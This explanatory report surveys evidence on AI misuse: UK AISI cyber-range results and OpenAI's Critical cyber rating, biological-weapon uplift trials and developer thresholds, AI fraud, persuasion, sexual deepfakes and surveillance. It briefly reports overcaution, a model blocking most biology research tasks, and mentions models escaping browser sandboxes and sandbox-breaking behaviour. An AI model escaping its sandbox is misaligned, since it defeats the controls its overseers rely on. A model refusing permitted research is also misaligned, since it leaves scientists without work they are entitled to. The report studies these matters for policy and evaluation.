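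AISI also measures progress with smaller tasks, by estimating how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI is cautious about these figures because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can't show how much further its ability extends.

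Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The institute expected no public model to finish it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen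 on its earlier ranges.

The result has several limitations. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections. A mistake in the network setup let the models reach internal machines from the start, although the models still had no passwords. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, whereas most organisations now depend on the cloud.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but nobody monitoring them, and The Last Ones had neither. A range without active defenders can show that a model is able to find a route and follow it to the end, but not whether it would finish before someone noticed and disconnected the machine, because setting off an alarm has no consequences. A real security team might stop a fifteen-hour attack in its second hour. The tests also don't measure how much a model helps a human attacker, who might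 do better with it than either would alone.

The results still matter despite these limitations, since many real organisations also have nobody monitoring their networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

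### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous abilities, contains capability thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws, of every degree of severity, in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
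- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had treated its models as High in cyber capability since February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it classified Astra as the first model at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

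The definition leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. It gives no number for "many" systems, and OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. In this case, outside evidence also supports the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current commercial products with no planted flaws, in which success on easy tasks rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. Success on medium tasks rose from 15% to 30%, so Astra still failed most of them. AISI's researchers consider the Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), but that assessment came almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

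Because of the rating, OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers when it released the model on 3 September. It planned to extend them later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the public version to refuse more requests. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often. OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

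Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate users' harmless work, including work unrelated to security. Staged access also gives criminals a reason to target the people who have it. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and the access programmes themselves.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

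The case that AI favours attackers starts from an old asymmetry. A defender has to protect every machine, while an attacker needs one that is unprotected. Cheap attempts make this worse. At $168 a run, an attacker who succeeded against only one network in a hundred would spend $16,800 on each break-in, which is little beside the $1.5 million or more that GTG-50020 sought from one victim. (A real attacker would also have to get a first foothold and avoid the safeguards, so the true cost would be higher.)

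AI also helps attackers recover when their tools are detected. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. Learning to recognise an attacker's tools used to gain defenders weeks, but may now gain them much less time.

Defenders can respond by searching for flaws first. A company can give a model access to its own source code and network, which an outsider normally lacks, and each flaw it repairs is closed to every attacker at once. AISI tried several frontier models on a copy of its own cloud systems and reports that all of them found things worth fixing. Defenders can also use AI to rehearse attacks. PNNL's *Faster adversary emulation helps defenders stop cyberattacks* (2026) describes an AI agent, built at an American government laboratory, that reconstructs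 complex attacks in minutes instead of weeks so that security staff can check whether their defenses would stop them.

The weakness in this reply is that finding a flaw does not repair it. Someone has to write the repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic lists rushing to exploit newly repaired flaws among the usual methods of opportunistic criminals.

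The time needed to install repairs, or "patches", is therefore central. In an invented example, attackers need 20 days after a patch appears to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a company takes 30 days to install it, so the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company still takes 30, it is exposed for 28. If the company gets down to 3 days, it is exposed for only 1, less than before AI. The same technology could thus help a cloud provider that updates its machines automatically and hurt a hospital that has to test every change on its scanners. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days.

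Patching alone isn't enough, though. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or tokens, and the remedies for those are stronger login checks and quicker cancellation. Response time matters in these cases because a security team that checks its alerts every morning will usually discover a three-hour break-in only after the attackers have left.

It also matters whether the supply of flaws runs out. If defenders can use this year's best model to fix most of the flaws it can find, attackers who get an equally good model next year will find few left. But if each new model exposes another large batch, attackers and defenders will have to race again after every release. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a single test, which suggests that many remain, at least in software as complicated as a browser.

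The defenders' head start will soon face its first test. Haigh expects models with abilities comparable to Astra's to be available for download during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind the frontier. Counting from Astra's release, they would catch up between January and March, though a jump this large could take longer to match. To judge whether defenders or attackers used the time better, governments would need to know how long organisations in each sector take to install urgent patches, and how soon after publication the first attacks arrive. The NCSC advises owners of old internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor to replace them or take them offline.

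## Biological and chemical weapons

Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack to AI assistance. In February 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. Peter Bergen's September review of terrorists' use of such weapons in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, includes no such case. The closest case in the review comes from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group that had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

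Biological and chemical weapons still dominate discussion of catastrophic misuse because a single successful attack could do so much harm. A contagious disease, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading harm long after the attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a former biologist, worries most about biological weapons because they are potentially so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Transformer explains that people who want to kill on that scale rarely have the expertise to do it. The fear is that AI will supply it. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so their worst case is smaller, though developers often assess the two together.

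The record of chemical and biological attacks so far is less frightening. According to Bergen, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the victims died from the blast, not the gas. Islamic State, which at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, produced only weak mustard gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a government biological weapons researcher had sent them. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. People who want to kill many others have usually had easier ways to do it than chemical or biological weapons. But nearly all of this history predates capable AI, so we can't use it to judge how much AI will change.

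### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and millions of dollars to spend on unusual weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

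In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, but apparently hurt nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. The most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain, but Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage anyway. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

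Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme did more harm than its biological one. On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012) reconstructs both programmes with the help of key insiders. At the launch of an earlier edition, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Even so, Bergen considers the death toll small for an attack by such a wealthy group in such a crowded, enclosed place.

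Aum's failure is good evidence that money, time and a university education aren't enough to make weapons that work. It is weaker evidence about what a more careful group could do, because Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The cult worked for years without finding out why its weapons didn't work, and a patient adviser might have helped with that. It is much less clear whether an adviser who could neither see nor touch the work could have made up for the staff's lack of skill.

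### Written knowledge and hands-on skill

A person can know all the instructions for a task and still fail because they lack what researchers call tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are learned through practice and hard to put into words. In a laboratory, these include keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

AI models are already very good at answering written questions about virology. The non-profit SecureBio has a 322-question test on what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22%, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on such questions in their own specialties in early 2025, according to METR (2026), which tests AI models. Novices who could consult a model scored 28% on the SecureBio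 test, better than the experts but only about half the score of the models working alone. This gap suggests that people don't get all the help a model could give them, though the novices may have had older models.

Scientists disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty is physical. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with research and planning but does little for the manual stages, which must all succeed in sequence. If she is right, better advice can't raise the overall chance of success much. But a novice who can describe each failure to a model and get a correction may learn faster than one with a textbook. Some laboratory work can also be outsourced, which is one reason governments are interested in screening customers and DNA orders.

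### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this disagreement experimentally in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they let 153 people with little laboratory experience use an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Under random assignment, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

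Participants attempted five stand-in tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, without being taught how to do them. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A difference of one person doesn't suggest that AI made anyone worse at the tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

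AI seemed to help more with partial progress. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, though this gap could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

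Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The model gave about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers in two months, but it does not show that they had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the lower completion rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their model's best estimate for the core tasks was an increase of about a third, which would raise the internet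 group's 6.6% completion rate to roughly 9%. The upper end of the model's interval would raise it to about 16%.

An average is also a poor guide to exceptional people. A developer with millions of users has to worry about the few who are unusually able and willing to spend two years on the problem, and the trial could not study them. But its participants had a far easier job than a real attacker, because they were given a working laboratory and materials and never had to join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

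A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. They reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But only 29 of them had followed a plan that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the apparent 21%.

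The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, so the others wouldn't necessarily have done as well with the right plan. Even so, this part of the barrier looks temporary. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect, which is a reason not to rely on the 2025 result for long.

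### Newer models and more skilled users

No large laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial without laboratory work, in which novices wrote plans concerning one dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3. Because people could already use Kimi K3, the comparison tests Beam's marginal risk. It can't show how much either model helps beyond what the internet alone provides, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection is running laboratory trials.

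The tasks given to participants differ widely across earlier studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects these studies, and the table shows some of them. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 experts, Anthropic, 2024 | Mixed CBRN questions | Not significant |
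| 8 people, Anthropic, 2025 | Laboratory work | No evidence of a benefit |
| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Planning exercise | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| 57 novices, 2026 | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 153 novices, Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Laboratory work | Not significant on the main outcome |

The largest effects come from written or on-screen tasks. This fits the view that lack of hands-on skill is the main obstacle, but the laboratory studies were also less able to detect an effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing the figures directly and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

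It also recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user. Someone working alone mainly gains information and still lacks practical skill. An organised group can divide the work, as Aum did. An insider, like the sender of the anthrax letters, may already have access to materials and know how to avoid checks, which makes safeguards on a model less useful. A state gains least in relative terms because it already has experts, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a large improvement to one that would fail anyway.

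There is therefore an important gap in the evidence about skilled users. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after an exercise in which teams of experts used it on difficult scientific problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, according to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new. Because these are opinions and estimates, and the extracts report no comparison group, they are only rough evidence of how much time the model saves.

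People with real expertise also appear to have tried to use models for dangerous work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. It is unclear from this wording whether the scientists intended to make a weapon.

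### Biological design tools

The studies above concern general chat models, which explain, advise and plan in ordinary language. Biological design tools are specialised models that work with proteins or genetic sequences. Some predict a protein's shape, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does, and others propose new designs. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and might help treat disease.

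A chat model could let more people attempt what experts can already do, while a design tool could let an expert make something that doesn't exist in nature. Using a design tool well generally takes training, though a chat model might help people use one. Design tools can be fairly small, and some are freely available, so a rule that applies only to the largest AI models could miss them.

Designing a toxic compound on a computer is still a long way from making a weapon. In a 2022 test for a Swiss government institute, an American drug company checked whether its software could be misused. Within hours, the software had designed thousands of potentially toxic compounds. Bergen quotes the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin as saying that nobody knew whether these compounds could be made or would be stable. Drug companies use the same method, and only a few of the millions of compounds they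 consider are worth producing.

### The developers' thresholds

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the level of assistance its policy addresses.

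Anthropic's policy now separates two capability thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside digest, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

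In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic judged that these limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In June it had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, although it judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, and it described the decision as much less clear than for previous models.

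The CB-1 rating is compatible with the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models more than a year older than Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues also tested whether there was good evidence of an effect, while a developer deciding on safeguards can act on a much lower probability than a scientist would need to announce a discovery.

### Precaution without proof

Direct proof of uplift would require either an attack or an experiment in which novices tried to make a real weapon, and no responsible laboratory would run such an experiment. Trials that use stand-in tasks are safer but slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested. A developer that waited for proof would nearly always act too late.

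A developer might have reason to add safeguards before it is sure they are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees a 5% chance that its model gives novices serious help, and that if the model does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 50 deaths a year. Safeguards that prevented most of this would be worth a good deal of inconvenience, even though the developer thinks they are 95% likely to be unnecessary.

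This argument is weak because its answer depends almost entirely on guesses. If the annual chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss falls to one death in 20 years. The downsides of precaution are easier to see. Claude Fable, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some scientists fear that such limits could slow drug discovery.

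Precautionary restrictions are easier to defend when a developer keeps narrowing them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic claims the safeguards are just as strong. Researchers can also apply for access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions.

Safeguards are worth these drawbacks only if they work, and outside testers have found serious gaps. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. According to CTC Sentinel, 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. SFist reports that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that one chatbot gave him details he hadn't thought to ask for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information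 and don't enable real harm. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement because publishing the answers would itself be dangerous.

### Companies that grade themselves

Biological ratings have the same weakness as OpenAI's cyber rating, in that the developer judges its own model and loses money if a strict rating delays a release or drives customers away. The blogger thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never made clear what score would have reached it. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 and criticised its reliance on labour-intensive tests, which outsiders would presumably find hard to repeat.

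A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic later added the requirement that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists. It calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A model that could significantly help well-resourced actors might have met the old threshold.

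Companies can be wrong about their safeguards as well as their models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded the verdict it had published in February. The company deserves some credit for disclosing this, but for about six months readers of the February verdict had little means of knowing that it was too favourable.

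Independent evaluation would help, provided that the evaluators can see a model's dangerous answers and don't depend on its developer for their income. Britain recently set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone to build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times. The companies' contribution may give the lab better access to models and expertise, but up to two thirds of its money would come from developers whose products it may have to criticise.

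## Fraud, propaganda, sexual imagery and surveillance

Misuse of AI to deceive, humiliate or control people is already common. It needs no laboratory and often little technical skill, and it can succeed even if the victim's computer is secure. Many figures are available, but most count what people reported or happened to find, so they don't measure the harm that AI caused.

### Fraud

A voice-cloning program uses a recording of a person to generate speech in their voice. Similar programs put one person's face on another in a video. Scam victims believe they recognise their chief executive or grandchild, so they skip the checks they would make with a stranger. Criminals also use AI to make false identity documents and social media profiles, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

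Automated conversation matters most in slower frauds, where the swindler may chat with a victim for weeks before asking for money. To use invented figures, if such a conversation earns $20 on average, because most people never pay, and costs $30 in labor, it isn't worth starting. If a language model can do the same work for $1, the swindler can profitably hold thousands of these conversations at once, including with people who will probably recognize the fraud.

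In March 2019, the head of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent. He recognised the accent and manner of speaking, and wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary as the caller asked. The story appears in *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a study of realistic recordings made or altered with AI, and comes from the company's insurer, which covered the loss. Nobody has released a recording or other proof that the voice was synthetic, and a good mimic might have fooled him.

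The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with $893 million in losses. That is about 4% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses from all cybercrime (SecureWorld, *FBI*, 2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Older adults accounted for $352 million, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

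SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, and the FBI agrees that it may be too low. Losses to frauds that involved AI were probably higher, since many victims never file a complaint and those fooled by a good imitation have no reason to mention AI. It is less clear that AI added that much to losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, and someone who lost that much to a scammer with an AI-generated profile might have lost it to one with stolen photographs. The FBI also has only one year of data, so its figures can't show a trend.

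### Propaganda

AI also reduces the tradeoff propagandists face between scale and quality, because a chatbot can argue with each person individually and answer their objections.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software assigned them at random to a model or a person without telling them which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

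The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 members of the public. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
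|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by an estimated one point at most, which could be chance, and the AI still led by about 4 points. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

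The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. Lying therefore seems unlikely to make a propagandist much less persuasive, at least within a single conversation with a stranger.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model raised an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three times. The canvassers might have done better face to face, and giving away a few pence is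 much easier than changing one's vote.

Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. An influence campaign would probably have to keep talking to people, or reach them just before they vote.

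The evidence on real campaigns is much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to converse with voters, but those reports don't show whether the conversations changed voters' opinions. To measure that, researchers would have to know whom a campaign reached and compare them with similar people it didn't reach, and covert operators have good reason to hide whom they reached. It therefore remains unproven that such campaigns have changed many opinions, let alone an election result.

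Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. The experiments paid participants to stay for the conversation, which a real campaign usually can't do. If a campaign messages a million voters, 1% of them have a proper conversation, and 3% of those change their vote, it has changed 300 votes. That would matter only in a very close contest.

Deepfakes can also cause political trouble when people wrongly believe a real recording is fake. In late 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked strange, and some people, including a Gabonese politician, called the video a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong with him. Ajder and colleagues, who advised on the case, report that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation.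 The government said Bongo had suffered a stroke.

### Sexual imagery

To make a sexual deepfake, someone uses a program to put a real person's face into a pornographic video or to replace the clothes in their picture with an invented naked body. This has become much easier. In 2019, one service that Ajder and colleagues examined needed 250 photographs and two days of processing. By 2023, according to a report described by Euronews (2023), someone could make a one-minute video for free in less than 25 minutes from one clear photograph.

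As with open-weight models, a developer can't easily undo the release of such a program. DeepNude, an app launched in June 2019, took 30 seconds to "undress" a woman in a photograph. It didn't work on men because its developers had trained it on images of women. The developers took it offline within a week, after press criticism brought a flood of visitors, but other people repackaged it and kept distributing it.

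The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, publishes counts of AI-generated material. The figures below come from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 figure in the first row is calculated from the growth rate.

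| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 |

The measured increase is 14%, 154% or more than 260-fold, depending on the row. If the first two rows use the same criteria, the number of still images fell by about a third while videos multiplied. One report can contain many images, and the counts depend on where analysts look, so they give a minimum for how much material exists and only a rough guide to its growth.

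The 491 reports are less than 0.2% of the 312,030 reports of abuse imagery that the IWF confirmed in 2025. But the AI-generated videos were more extreme. According to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 65% of them fell into the most serious category in British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The imagery can also harm real children, because offenders can use a real child's face.

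It is often claimed that 96% or 98% of all deepfakes are pornographic, and that 99% or 100% of the people in the pornographic ones are women. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* traced these figures to two security companies. Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company, produced the 96% and 100% figures in 2019. Security Hero produced the 98% and 99% figures in 2023 using a similar method.

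Deeptrace found 14,678 videos by searching for deepfake pornography websites, looking for the word "deepfake" on large pornography sites and counting videos on YouTube channels devoted to deepfakes. This method finds videos that their makers openly present as fake. It misses fraudsters' video calls and undetected political forgeries, so it may overstate the share of deepfakes that are sexual. It also misses images that teenagers share privately.

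The 100% figure has an even narrower basis. Deeptrace took names from video titles on five pornographic websites and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people, so the figure mainly describes celebrities. Ajder says in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that his team didn't find a single pornographic deepfake of a man. Sampling probably can't explain such a lopsided result, so it is reasonable to conclude that the openly published videos overwhelmingly target women, but not to apply the exact percentages to every deepfake.

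*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found that in November 2023 one website held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. The videos had more than 1.5 billion views.

### Surveillance and repression

Watching an entire population has traditionally required a large staff. If people in a city make 10,000 hours of phone calls a day, listening to all of them would take 1,250 officers working eight hours each. If software transcribes the calls and selects 1% for review, 13 officers can do the work. A smaller staff also means fewer people who might leak information or refuse an order, and governments' dependence on such people has long limited repression.

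Leaked documents show part of this process in Xinjiang, a region of western China home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data about residents and sent local officials lists of people flagged as suspicious. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", detained 706 as criminal suspects and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They were temporarily unable to detain another 5,508.

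These four groups make up 98% of the people flagged, so the officials' checks must have cleared very few of them. Police who had to prove each suspicion in court would probably find such long lists useless, but false alarms are a much smaller problem for a government willing to lock people up without proof.

The platform helped choose whom to investigate, but people still made the visits and arrests. The bulletin orders officials to visit homes and question residents, criticizes careless checking, and lists obstacles such as phones registered under false names. It gives no estimate of how many more officials the same search would have needed without the platform.

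It is also unclear how much of the platform was AI in today's sense. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) calls the platform a "big data program" and describes its selection of people as arbitrary. Human Rights Watch also cites credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million people in camps, but that figure covers the whole campaign, and the share that depended on the software is unknown.

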